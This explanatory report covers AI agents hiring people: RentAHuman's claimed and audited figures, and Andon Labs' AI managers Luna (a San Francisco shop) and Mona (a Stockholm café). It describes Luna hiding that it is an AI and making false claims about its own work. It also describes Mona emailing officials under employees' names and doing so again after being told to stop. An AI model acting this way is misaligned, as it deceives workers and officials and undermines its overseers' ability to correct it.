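Andon Labs took responsibility for the permanent staff at its San Francisco shop by employing them itself. The shop's agent also hired contractors for one-off jobs, finding painters on Yelp and commissioning a muralist (Banapana, 2026). Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* explains that, under RentAHuman's terms, every agent has a client behind it who is responsible for what it does and must pay the people it hires. These terms protect workers only if they can find out who the client is.

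RentAHuman is the closest thing to a public test of Andon Labs' view that AI employers are inevitable, and it has attracted far more workers than employers.

### 800,000 profiles

Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer who had worked in cryptocurrency, created the website RentAHuman. An agent can contact people on the site directly or post a public task, which the site calls a bounty. According to the home page, the client then chooses a person, or lets an agent choose, reviews proof that the work is finished, and releases the money from escrow, where a third party has held it. Clubic reports a fee of 18% on top of the worker's pay, so a job that pays $100 costs the client $118.

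Sign-ups grew very quickly. Liteplo claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Within days, the claimed totals were more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. That is about 1,000 workers per agent. The company's Y Combinator directory entry, *RentAHuman*, gives Liteplo's figure of 500,000 users after two weeks. JURIST quoted 776,000 in July, and Clubic later found more than 800,000 profiles. The home page has also shown 787,000.

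Creating a profile is free, and early on many of these people could not have been paid. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reports that only 13% of users had connected a cryptocurrency wallet, which The News International describes as necessary for getting paid at the time. Gadget Review concludes that most had signed up for the novelty, though some may have been waiting for an offer before they connected a wallet. The wallet figure is also out of date, since Clubic describes withdrawals through Stripe, an ordinary payments company.

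Gadget Review reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000. The gap could have been due to a technical fault or an inflated count.

Liteplo also claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Recurring revenue usually comes from subscriptions, so it is a poor measure of how much clients paid for tasks. The home page gives totals for profiles, countries and press features, but not for completed jobs.

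### Who posted the jobs, and how many got done

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) provides an independent count from the site's third week, based on a download of the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. The count shows little recorded work compared with the number of sign-ups.

| Measure in February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers, as claimed by the site | 539,000 |
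| Public listings | 303 |
| Listings posted through software | 99 |
| Listings marked as completed | 37 |
| Completed listings with a worker recorded | 2 |

The site's home page advertised 12,049 bounties, but the site had only 303 listings. The larger figure exactly matches the number of workers those listings had room for, since a single listing could ask for hundreds of people to follow a social media account. In Mehta and Deshkumar's table, 0.8% of those places had been filled, but a count in their text works out at 2.4%.

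Listings drew plenty of applicants, with a median of 29. Two completed listings had a worker on record. That count may understate the work done, because a client could close a listing by hand without recording who had done the job. But a client could also mark a job as completed when nobody had done any work.

To find out who was hiring, Mehta and Deshkumar looked at how each poster had connected to the site. About a third of the listings came through software rather than the website, though this share fell to about 24% after the launch week. The busiest software account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, which is very fast for someone typing. The share is only a rough guide to how many listings agents posted, because people can also post through software and agents can use the website through a browser.

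A later audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), found even fewer signs of agents. It examined 779 tasks advertised by 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. The poster was labelled "human" on 676 tasks and "agent" or "bot" on 72 (9%), and the label was unclear on the other 31. The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 display names, and one name posted half of them.

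These labels miss some agents. In February, all 99 listings that arrived through software were labelled "human". A worker could not have relied on the label to tell whether an AI was hiring him, so the site had much the same disclosure problem as Bengt. Even so, Liteplo says the posters are usually people who manage or use agents, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. Agents probably posted a minority of the jobs, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many they posted without a person telling them to.

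The second audit does not show how many jobs workers finished. Clients had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings, but YeckehZaare warns against treating those as failed work, because a public listing does not show what a worker submitted or received. YeckehZaare also searched two rival markets and found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

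### Two days, no pay

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to get work on the site in February 2026. Wilkins reports in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers first asked for $20 an hour, below the default rate of $50. Nobody contacted him, even after he cut his rate to $5.

Rogers then applied for posted tasks. One offered $10 for listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, but he never got an answer. Another offered $110 for delivering flowers to Anthropic, and an agent called Adi accepted him almost immediately. When he found out that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up, he decided not to do it. Adi then messaged him as often as every 30 minutes to ask whether he had delivered the flowers.

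His last job was putting up flyers for 50 cents each. The Decoder reports that he took a taxi to collect them, and his contact changed the meeting point during the ride. When he got there, the flyers weren't ready and he was told to come back that afternoon. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task was advertising for AI start-ups.

Wilkins takes this as evidence that agents are nowhere near able to act as middlemen. The half-hourly messages support him, because a competent manager would have realised much sooner that Rogers was not coming and found someone else. But Rogers might have made $110 if he had not abandoned, out of pride, the only job an agent accepted him for. It is also unclear whether an agent or a person mishandled the flyers. Rogers's two days are stronger evidence that the site had little work than that agents cannot organise it.

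iProfesional relays interviews by the Spanish newspaper *El País* with four other people who had offered their services on the site. None had ever received a job from an AI. One, Gustavo Pérez Tempranillo, said some clients never paid him and others paid only after he insisted. His account held three dollars. Another applied to make a video for about $300 and got no reply.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tried a job themselves. One of them applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The client never accepted the application or paid. Escrow is little help here, because the client gets what it wants before agreeing to hire anyone. A single trial can't show how common this is, but the researchers think it may partly explain why so many people applied and so few places were filled.

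Some people did complete jobs. In March 2026, an agent called Klawfman hired a man named Alvarez to return a lobster to the sea, and he sent back video of it on the ocean floor. Futurism reports that the agent said it had released $270 from escrow, while Alvarez complained that he had worked for two days and not been paid. The people running the agent said they had sent the money but that something might have gone wrong, since the site "barely works for human users". They had also been involved in the job themselves, so the agent did not act entirely on its own.

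Someone earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that said an AI had hired them. According to iProfesional, the client was actually Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist.

### Why willing workers were not enough

Having many applicants only helps the client find someone who might take the job. The client still has to choose one, explain the work, check the result and pay. Gadget Review describes a $40 task to collect a parcel from a post office in San Francisco. It attracted 30 applicants, but two days later nobody had done it. The reason is unknown, though more applicants probably wouldn't have helped.

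Explaining a job is difficult for an agent because the worker sees only what the agent included. Mehta and Deshkumar found an automated system that asked people to phone an organisation and send the answers to a web address. Some of the addresses referred to whichever computer opened them, so a worker who followed the instructions would have sent the answers to his own machine. The researchers treat these addresses as a sign that software wrote the listings, but the addresses also meant that even a willing worker couldn't carry out the instructions. Bengt had a phone, so Vadim could have asked about anything unclear.

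Checking the result is harder without a camera on the site. Clients on RentAHuman mostly have to rely on what workers send them. Of the 779 listings YeckehZaare examined, 37% required photos, 27% required video and 31% required proof of the worker's identity. About a fifth required work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion. These demands can make a job much less attractive than its pay suggests, especially if workers have to give personal details to a client they cannot identify.

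The proof may still be inadequate. A photo of someone holding a sign in a square doesn't show that they stood there for two hours. A continuous video would help, but a person or an agent would have to watch it.

Listings labelled as coming from agents or bots asked for photos more often than those labelled human (57% against 35%), and more often involved acting in the physical world (75% against 45%). These differences would be expected if agents hire people mainly to do what they cannot do themselves and then need a photo to check that it was done. But so many of the agent and bot listings came from one name that the differences may reflect a few clients' habits, and YeckehZaare does not regard them as confirmed.

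Bengt's hire went well partly because Andon Labs had arranged what was missing here. The agent could see the roof, had a bank account and worked for a company that wanted the experiment to succeed. On an open market, a worker may not know whether anyone is supervising the agent or will answer when a payment fails.

RentAHuman now also appeals directly to human customers. Its home page still offers to give an AI a body, but it invites visitors to put a sign on a busy corner, test an app on real users or find out which of several designs people prefer. This makes sense for a company with hundreds of thousands of workers and, according to its founder, mostly human clients.

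## How did an AI shop manager recruit its staff?

In spring 2026, Andon Labs told Luna, the AI agent in charge of its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, to find staff who would work there every week. Luna advertised the work, interviewed about 20 people and hired two. It decided not to tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked.

### The shop and the people behind it

Andon Market sells books, candles, board games and similar goods in Cow Hollow, an upscale neighbourhood. The most detailed outside account is NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* Luna, the shop's AI manager, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but speaks through a faster, cheaper Google model that gets confused more easily. Luna has a company card, email, a phone line and still images from a security camera, and can spend up to about $100,000. Andon Labs also took on a three-year lease at $7,500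 a month, or $270,000 in total.

Accounts differ on when the shop opened. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* and Pirate Wires both give 1 April 2026. NBC News reported a grand opening on Friday 10 April, after a soft launch earlier that week. NBC's date for the grand opening is more reliable because its reporters were in the shop that day.

Before Luna could recruit anyone, people at Andon Labs had to do several things:

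- They signed the lease, which needed a handwritten signature and a notary.
- They obtained the permits. Petersson said that Luna "sometimes struggled" with such legal matters, according to SFist (2026).
- They built Luna's software and opened its bank and email accounts.
- They wrote its first instructions.

They also continued to approve its larger purchases. Petersson nevertheless told *USA Today* that Luna "has full autonomy" apart from the lease, a remark that NDTV repeats. Luna gave NBC News an even less accurate account, saying that its work had included "signing the lease".

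According to NBC News, Luna's instructions listed hiring an employee to run the shop as a priority before the launch. Luna therefore deserves credit for how it recruited staff but not for recognising that it needed them, although Andon Labs said in a statement relayed by NDTV that Luna quickly understood this.

Luna was soon giving instructions to its operators' staff as well. After ordering an internet connection, it asked its main contact, Andon Labs employee Leah Stamm, to be at the shop at 8 a.m. the next day, a Sunday, to set up the router. Luna had booked the visit without checking whether she was free.

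### More than 100 applications for two jobs

Much of what is known about the recruitment comes from Andon Labs' launch post, which PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* dates to 9 April. According to the post, as quoted by The Indian Express, Luna took five minutes to make profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, write a job description, upload articles of incorporation to verify the business and get the listings online. Luna relied heavily on having a registered company behind it, and an applicant who checked the listing would have found a real firm.

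The job title was "Store Operations Associate". Luna chose the pay, the location and how people would apply. The number of candidates then fell quickly at each stage of hiring.

| Stage | Number | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 100 | Luna, in an email to NBC News |
| Interviews | About 20 | Andon Labs |
| Job offers | About half of those interviewed | Andon Labs |
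| Hires | Two, or three by one employee's account | Andon Labs; the employee |

Nobody outside the company has checked the first three figures, and Luna's is the least reliable. In a phone call with NBC News, Luna said it had ordered tea for the shop and explained why the tea suited the brand. Minutes later it emailed to say that the shop did not sell tea. Petersson said Luna was much more reliable in writing, but Luna's claim to have signed the lease was in writing.

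The listing did not mention an AI, so people were applying for what looked like an ordinary shop job. Even if the application figure is right, it does not measure how many people would work for an AI.

Luna rejected many applicants at once. It turned down students who wanted part-time work and, according to The Indian Express, applicants who had majored in computer science or physics. Luna objected that none of them had worked in retail or would understand how to be "the face of the store". These are reasonable criteria for a job that consists largely of greeting customers and handling stock. Felix Johnson, one of the people Luna hired, did have a lot of experience helping to manage shops.

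Luna probably learned little from the interviews that it could not have read in an application. They lasted between five and 15 minutes, RetailWire reports, and Luna did most of the talking, which the founders explained by saying that AIs are "absolutely terrible at being concise". Luna still offered a job to about half the people it interviewed.

Luna made offers after about half of its 20 interviews, or about ten offers, but only two people took the job. No one has explained the gap, which would otherwise be the episode's best evidence of how people respond to an AI employer. Some of the others may have declined because of the AI, the pay or the hours. Luna may also have offered the same two jobs to ten people and then withdrawn the other offers, which would have been unfair to anyone who had already accepted.

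Sources disagree on how many people Luna hired. NBC News, Observer and Bloomberg all describe two employees, and Observer calls them full-time. Luna names only two, Felix and Kaia, in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote 13 days after the shop opened. But an employee told Pirate Wires that he had worked there part-time from the start and was one of three people Luna had hired. If he is right, Luna hired a part-time worker after rejecting students because they wanted part-time work. Two is the better-supported figure for the opening, although much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs and Luna.

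### Who set the pay

Luna first offered Johnson $21 an hour. Bloomberg reports that he bargained it up to $24 and was pleased with the result. The increase is about 14%, or roughly $6,000 a year at 40 hours a week. Andon Labs pays the wages, so Luna was agreeing to spend the company's money.

Luna was clearly better at setting pay than Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office, which had offered an employee $10 an hour to guard a fridge. It did less well on benefits, at first offering only a discount on the shop's merchandise and no health insurance. The package later improved, but NBC News does not report who changed it or how.

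Human employers also pay experienced applicants more when they ask, so Johnson's raise isn't necessarily another case of a person talking an agent into a concession. With a larger staff, though, an agent that gives way to whoever bargains hardest could end up paying people quite different wages for the same job. The other employee's pay isn't public, so it is unclear from this one negotiation whether that happened here.

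### What applicants learned about their interviewer

Luna interviewed applicants on Google Meet with its camera off, which some of them found odd. According to bzh.life's Ukrainian-language article *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, one applicant politely pointed out that the camera was off and they could not see the interviewer's face. Luna agreed and explained that it was an AI and had no face.

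That answer was honest, and it fits the rule described by NBC News that Luna disclosed it was an AI only if someone asked. Backlund described this a little more loosely to Observer, saying that Luna sometimes chose not to disclose it. Il Sole 24 Ore reported more harshly that Luna revealed its identity only when cornered.

An Andon Labs employee asked Luna why it had left this out. Luna replied that it would not lead with the fact in a job listing because that would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants" before they had read about the role. Luna therefore probably did not simply forget to mention it in the listing. The reply is weaker evidence about the interviews, because the voice applicants heard probably came from the Google model, not the model that wrote the reply.

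Luna's reason also applies only to the listing. A short advertisement has little room to explain what an AI manager does, and a misleading first impression could put people off. But by the interview, applicants had read about the role and could ask questions. Observer shortened the quotation and left out the reference to the listing, so the reason seems to justify Luna's silence on the calls as well.

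If Luna was right that good applicants would leave, the information mattered to them, which is a strong reason to tell them before they gave up time for an interview. If Luna had told them at the start of the call, they would have spent a few minutes and the effort of applying. Because Luna waited for them to ask, only those who were already suspicious learned the truth.

Johnson, one of those people, told NBC News that he had been wary because Indeed has a lot of AI scams. In a television interview quoted by SFist, he said he had asked Luna whether he would ever speak to a human during the interview process, and Luna said no. That answer was accurate, but it covered only the interviews. SFist reports that Luna did not tell its two hires up front that an AI would be their only boss. Johnson came away "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised".

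*What happens when AI runs a store*, a Sources newsletter article based partly on a visit to the shop, describes a second employee's similar experience. She said her phone interview had gone smoothly, but she found it jarring that Luna revealed it was an AI only towards the end. It is unclear whether she had asked.

Both employees therefore knew before they started work that they were dealing with an AI, and took the job anyway. Luna answered honestly when asked, unlike GPT-4, which told the TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment. The roughly 80 applicants who never got an interview were worse off, because the listing did not identify who was judging them and they had no call in which to ask.

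Andon Labs shares responsibility for this. The company says it monitors every interaction, and one of its employees knew enough about the omission to question Luna. If Luna was still recruiting at the time, the company could have told it to disclose. Andon Labs did publicise the problem, and daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch post, lists it among the experiment's notable behaviour issues.

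Nobody tested Luna's prediction by posting a second listing that mentioned the AI. Disclosure might have deterred some experienced shop workers and attracted other applicants who were curious. Other studies have randomly assigned job applicants to AI or human interviewers, which is a much better way to find out how people react.

### The painters and the muralist

Luna also hired people to fit out the shop. According to the launch post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, it found painters on the review site Yelp, sent an inquiry, gave them instructions by phone, paid them when they had finished and left a review. NDTV reports that it hired another contractor to build furniture and put up shelves.

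While looking for a painter on TaskRabbit, Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, probably because it had trouble with the menu for choosing a country, according to NBC News. Afghanistan comes first in most alphabetical lists of countries, so Luna may have left the menu at its first entry. The mistake shows that an agent can write a good job description and still send it to someone who couldn't do the work.

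The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the error in its incident database. Its entry, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), describes the error as a malfunction with potential harm, but treats Luna's false statements and its surveillance of workers as actual harms. That ranking seems right, because a wrong country on a form is easy to correct, while a contractor may not realise for days that an email is misleading.

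Luna wrote to several local businesses through Yelp to ask whether they could paint its logo, a smiling moon face it had designed, on the back wall, and attached pictures of the design. The artist who painted it told NBC News that they did not know at first that they were dealing with an AI. They said the exchange had felt like a scam until they confronted Luna, and called the situation "a bit demoralizing and depressing".

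The artist avoids using AI and objects to it on environmental grounds, so they might well have turned the job down if they had known an AI was hiring them. They also said they enjoy painting signs for local businesses partly because they get to know the owners. They finished the mural but asked NBC News not to name them because they feared Luna might retaliate. There is no sign that it did, but a worker who doesn't know what an agent can do may be afraid of it, and Luna had given the artist little reason to trust it.

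The agent got the mural done, but this is poor evidence that the artist was willing to work for an AI, because they agreed before they knew it was one. Vadim, who assembled the gym for Bengt, had not minded the same lack of disclosure. An agent that contacts strangers usually can't tell in advance who will mind, so it can't safely assume that a given person won't.

Luna went beyond omitting information when it wrote to an art vendor about bulk discounts. It said it "would be happy to come by the studio to discuss", which it couldn't do.

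### Who the employer is

An AI agent cannot legally employ anyone, so Andon Labs is the employer. In its statement on the shop, the company promises staff guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protections. Its own employees also step in on personnel matters, such as what to pay someone when Luna cancels a shift at short notice.

People decided that Andon Market should have staff, and a human-run company took on the duty to pay them. Between those two steps, Luna, the shop's AI manager, appears to have written the listing, chosen whom to interview, picked the successful applicants and agreed their pay. That is most of what a recruiter does, so it is fair to say that an AI recruited people, but not that it employed them. The shop's own publicity does not make this clear. Its website presents Luna as the owner, calls the shop "AI-owned" and has Luna taking credit for every hire. Petersson,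 according to Fortune (2026), describes his company's businesses as having no human "decision-makers".

Johnson accepted a job with guaranteed wages from a registered company, and could turn to human staff if something went wrong. His decision shows that an experienced worker can be willing to work for an AI manager when those protections are in place, but it is much weaker evidence that he would have trusted Luna alone to pay him. The painters and the muralist are a better test of that, because they were not employees and the company's promise about wages did not cover them.

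Andon Labs' statement also claims that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but adds "For now". One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued that if Luna can dismiss staff, their livelihoods do depend on its judgement, and that if people check all its decisions, the experiment is a weaker test of an AI manager than the company suggests. Another proposed letting Luna remove people from the shop while Andon Labs kept paying them, which would protect the workers and still leave Luna with a real decision to make.

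Other commenters wanted a record of which decisions came from Luna and which from its operators. Luna replied in its post with examples rather than logs. It said it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the staff's schedule, all without human approval, but took broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board". Without the logs, outsiders can't check how much help it had with recruitment. Andon Labs has an interest in the answer because the main aim, Backlund told NBC News, was to show that AI can "hire and manage humans".

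In the same post, Luna wrote that it could technically fire its employees but "wouldn't do it lightly". It dismissed one in August 2026, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), so the company's guarantees did not include a permanent job at the shop.

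## How well did AI managers run a shop and a café day to day?

The AI agent Luna hired staff for Andon Market and then had to run the shop with them. In the same month, April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm under another agent, Mona. The agents could deal with suppliers, forms and staff at any hour, but both businesses lost money, and employees often had to work around bad orders, missed deadlines and gaps in the schedule.

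### An opening day with nobody on the rota

Luna had the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work there, SFist reports. It also assigned too few people to busy weekend hours and changed this only after talking to the team, according to bzh.life, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The two accounts may describe the same mistake.

Scheduling two or three employees is one of a shop manager's simpler jobs. A human manager who forgets to do it can open the shop and serve customers until someone arrives. Luna could not, so an empty rota meant the shop stayed shut unless someone came in at short notice.

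Luna managed its employees over Slack, where it gave them tasks, reacted to sales and asked for photos of the shop. In its post for Andon Market, it claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, including writing to vendors, setting prices and updating the website.

The requests for photos suggest that the still images from the security camera didn't show Luna everything it needed. They also showed it the staff at work. Many shop workers are used to a camera over the till, but a human manager rarely has time to go through the footage. An agent can examine every image it receives, and Luna also set the workers' shifts.

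### Candles, price tags and tea

Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna repeatedly ordered too many candles, and bzh.life adds that there were too many different scented ones. The stock also included the word game Bananagrams, Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a history of nuclear weapons.

Resident also mentions missing price tags and confusing prices. Luna set the prices, but an employee had to put the tags on the products. A manager that works from a stock list can easily overlook a missing tag, because every item on the list has a price beside it. Resident doesn't explain whether Luna forgot to ask for the tags or the staff didn't get round to them.

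Luna's false statements made more work for the same people. Luna apparently repeated the claim about a tea order that NBC News heard on the phone, since Resident writes that Andon Labs reported Luna telling callers about it. An employee would have had to tell anyone who came in for tea that the shop didn't sell any.

### What the shop earned

By the time of Bloomberg's report in April, the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, bzh.life reports. That figure seems too low, unless Luna left out costs that Andon Labs paid separately. Of the roughly $15,000 a month it would bring in, $7,500 would go to rent and about $4,200, before taxes, to one full-time employee on Felix Johnson's $24 an hour. The remaining $3,300 or so wouldn't cover a second full-time employee and the stock. Luna also applied for a loan, but bzh.life does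 not report the result.

Less than two weeks after the opening, Luna predicted that the shop would turn a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. When the local news site SFGate visited in September 2026, the shop had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Five months after its launch, and two months after Luna's deadline, the shop was still open but had not turned a profit.

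These losses are hard to blame on Luna alone. The founders chose an expensive street and told reporters from the start that they did not expect to make much money. Nobody ran a similar shop nearby with a human manager, who might have lost money too. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs, and admits that his own article helps with that. If he is right, the company can be satisfied with very low sales as long as the shop keeps attracting press coverage.

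### A café with an AI manager

Andon Labs leased premises in Vasastan, in central Stockholm, then gave the lease and some starting capital to Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini model. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, said Mona was instructed to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

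Mona began well. It read the lease and listed tasks in order of urgency, including registering the food business, getting the landlord's approval and paying a $13,000 deposit on time, according to an Andon Labs post summarised in PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona also arranged electricity and internet, designed a menu and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. The café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026).

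Euronews (2026) reports that, according to Hanna Petersson, Mona identified the need for someone to make the coffee. It advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, held interviews and hired two baristas. One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, described the process to a columnist who visited in June for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The first line of the advertisement stated that an AI was hiring. About 30 people applied, including some with doctorates and some who worked in technology. Mona interviewed Grzelczak on a video call, using only a voice, and chose him over those applicants. He had made coffee for four years.

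Luna had not disclosed that it was an AI, on the grounds that this would deter good applicants. Mona disclosed it in the first line of its advertisement and still hired Grzelczak, an experienced worker. Mona had 30 applicants for two jobs, which is a healthy number. The two cases can't show how many people disclosure deters, because the jobs, cities and job markets were different.

The café's customers had more chance than Luna's applicants to find out that the manager was an AI. A large screen in the café explains the experiment and shows its revenue and balance, and people can pick up a phone to talk to Mona, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. However, Business Today reports that most customers order and leave without realising that the manager isn't human.

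### Permits, and the names on the emails

Mona handled much of the paperwork itself. It applied to the police for permission to put tables outside, using an online service that did not require BankID, the electronic ID that Swedes use to log in to banks and public services. Mona couldn't have a BankID because each one belongs to a person, so a human had to log in to services that required it.

Mona generated a sketch of the seating area for the application, although it had never seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

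Mona took a worse shortcut with the city's alcohol licensing department. It wrote to officials under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that they would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under another employee's name. Many of Luna's false statements could have been careless inventions, but Mona expected to gain from this one. It may have repeated the behaviour because it had lost the correction from memory, or because it thought the objection was only about using the first employee's name. Two employees had their names on emails they hadn't written, and the officials could not tell who was responsible for the application.

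### 120 eggs and no stove

In its first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas explained that they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, but the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

Fresh tomatoes were spoiling before the baristas could use them, so Mona then ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. These keep much longer, but they are too wet for a fresh sandwich. Grzelczak told Euronews there were 15 kg, but he may have been counting a different delivery or what was left.

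A photo of the kitchen would have prevented Mona's egg order but probably not its tomato order. Mona could only have learned that there was no stove if someone had told it or shown it the kitchen. But it shouldn't have needed to see the kitchen to recognize that eggs can explode when heated quickly or that canned tomatoes are wet. Cookbooks and websites cover both facts, and a model trained on huge amounts of text would very likely have answered correctly if asked about them directly. Mona apparently didn't take them into account before ordering.

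Mona also bought supplies in the wrong quantities: 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, nine litres of coconut milk, ten litres of oil, four first-aid kits and industrial rubbish bags. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". Grzelczak told Euronews that he had made it especially for Mona "as a present".

The café had too many gloves but sometimes ran out of bread. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the bakery's deadline on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Mona also missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. It placed ten orders with a supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery fees.

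### How the baristas made it work

The baristas corrected Mona by telling it about things it couldn't see. For example, Mona agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after Grzelczak pointed out that they went off before anyone bought them. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that Mona usually sided with the staff on small matters, but it did not agree to everything. When he asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona checked the price and bought a cheaper cold plate, which was reasonable for a business short of money.

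Some mistakes had to be dealt with before anyone could discuss them. One emergency order arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it. Nextgov/FCW describes a Sunday delivery, possibly the same one, whose driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. A manager who had waited outside the locked café before would probably have foreseen this problem.

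Nextgov/FCW also reports that Mona booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff. But according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language article *Закупив помідори і яйця* (2026), Mona warned a barista about a 150-person event that nobody had planned. If both reports describe the same event, at least one is wrong.

A woman from Andon Labs lives nearby and helps with the till and technical problems. She rarely comes in, because the company wants Mona to manage without her, so the baristas are Mona's main source of information about the café. The phone did not work when the visiting columnist tried to use it to interview Mona, so Grzelczak had to relay the questions and answers.

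### A new model, and no cinnamon buns

By June, Andon Labs had switched Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Grzelczak noticed a change in its behaviour. The earlier version had been relaxed, took its time answering and considered his ideas. The new one checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some.

When the columnist visited, there were no cinnamon buns because Mona had not ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. In April, Mona had bought too much of almost everything. By the time of the visit, it was asking more questions about stock but leaving the counter half empty.

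One barista's impression and one bad day are weak evidence about which model is the better manager. The café was also nearly out of money by then, which could explain why the new model bought less. Still, Mona was asking staff to account for sales that its own ordering had made impossible.

### Where the money went

The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks. Mona made two deals. A customer paid 9,000 kronor for 300 QR codes that people could exchange for a free coffee. That was 30 kronor a cup, and the café still had to make the coffees. A start-up paid 3,000 kronor to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the 44,000 kronor includes both payments, they made up 27% of the total.

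The next figures came from an Associated Press story carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The columnist read the balance off the café's screen in June, and Tuutti (2026) reported on it again in November in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

| Date in 2026 | Sales | Money left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | 44,000 kronor | Not reported | PYMNTS |
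| May | More than $5,700 since opening | Under $5,000 of more than $21,000 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| June | Not reported | 18,486 of 300,000 kronor | Nextgov/FCW |
| November | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days | Not reported | Tuutti |

The two starting budgets do not match. At the exchange rate PYMNTS used, $21,000 is only about 200,000 kronor. Andon Labs may have added another 100,000 kronor between the reports. If so, the café had also spent most of that by June.

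The early loss makes Mona's shopping look more costly than it was. The Associated Press reports that much of the money went on one-time set-up costs. The $13,000 deposit alone would account for most of the drop by May if Mona paid it from the budget, and a tenant can usually expect to get a deposit back. Landymore blames needless supplies for using up more than three quarters of the budget, but that is hard to believe because napkins, gloves and canned tomatoes are cheap.

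The later figures are more damaging because they date from after the set-up. On the day of the June visit, the café lost 715 kronor before lunch. At 715 kronor a day, the remaining 18,486 kronor would have lasted less than four weeks. The café was still open in November, so Andon Labs has probably put in more money since.

By then, the café had few customers left. In spring, dozens of curious people had come every day, according to B1 TV's *În Stockholm a apărut prima cafenea administrată de AI*, a Romanian report based on reporting by the news agency AFP. In November, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's token costs, the fees for the text that the model reads and writes, matched or exceeded the day's revenue, even before rent, coffee and wages were counted.

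Much of the early trade probably came from novelty, which would have faded under any manager. But people who came out of curiosity in spring could have become regulars, and a café that runs out of buns and sandwiches gives them little reason to come back.

### What the baristas thought of their boss

Despite the shelf of mistakes, Grzelczak found working for Mona much nicer than his jobs at other cafés. In Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, he called Mona a surprisingly good boss that communicated well and let him speak his mind and add his own items to the menu. Some of this freedom may have come from Mona's limits, since a manager that can't taste the food has good reason to let a barista help with the menu.

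One barista told a local Swedish newspaper that he worried before every delivery because he never knew what Mona had ordered. He had liked his job interview, in which Mona's only criteria were that he was nice and could make coffee. He thought AI was more likely to replace middle managers and chief executives than baristas. He also thought Mona would have struggled without him, and the record of the first months supports this.

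The working conditions were less attractive than these comments suggest. B1 TV reports that Mona offered competitive pay but sent messages at all hours of the night and ignored requests for leave. Andon Labs' own post on the café also mentions the midnight messages, and says Mona asked baristas to pick up supplies on their way to work and pay with their personal credit cards, while praising them as "absolute legends". The café was running out of money, so Mona was in effect asking its employees to lend it some.

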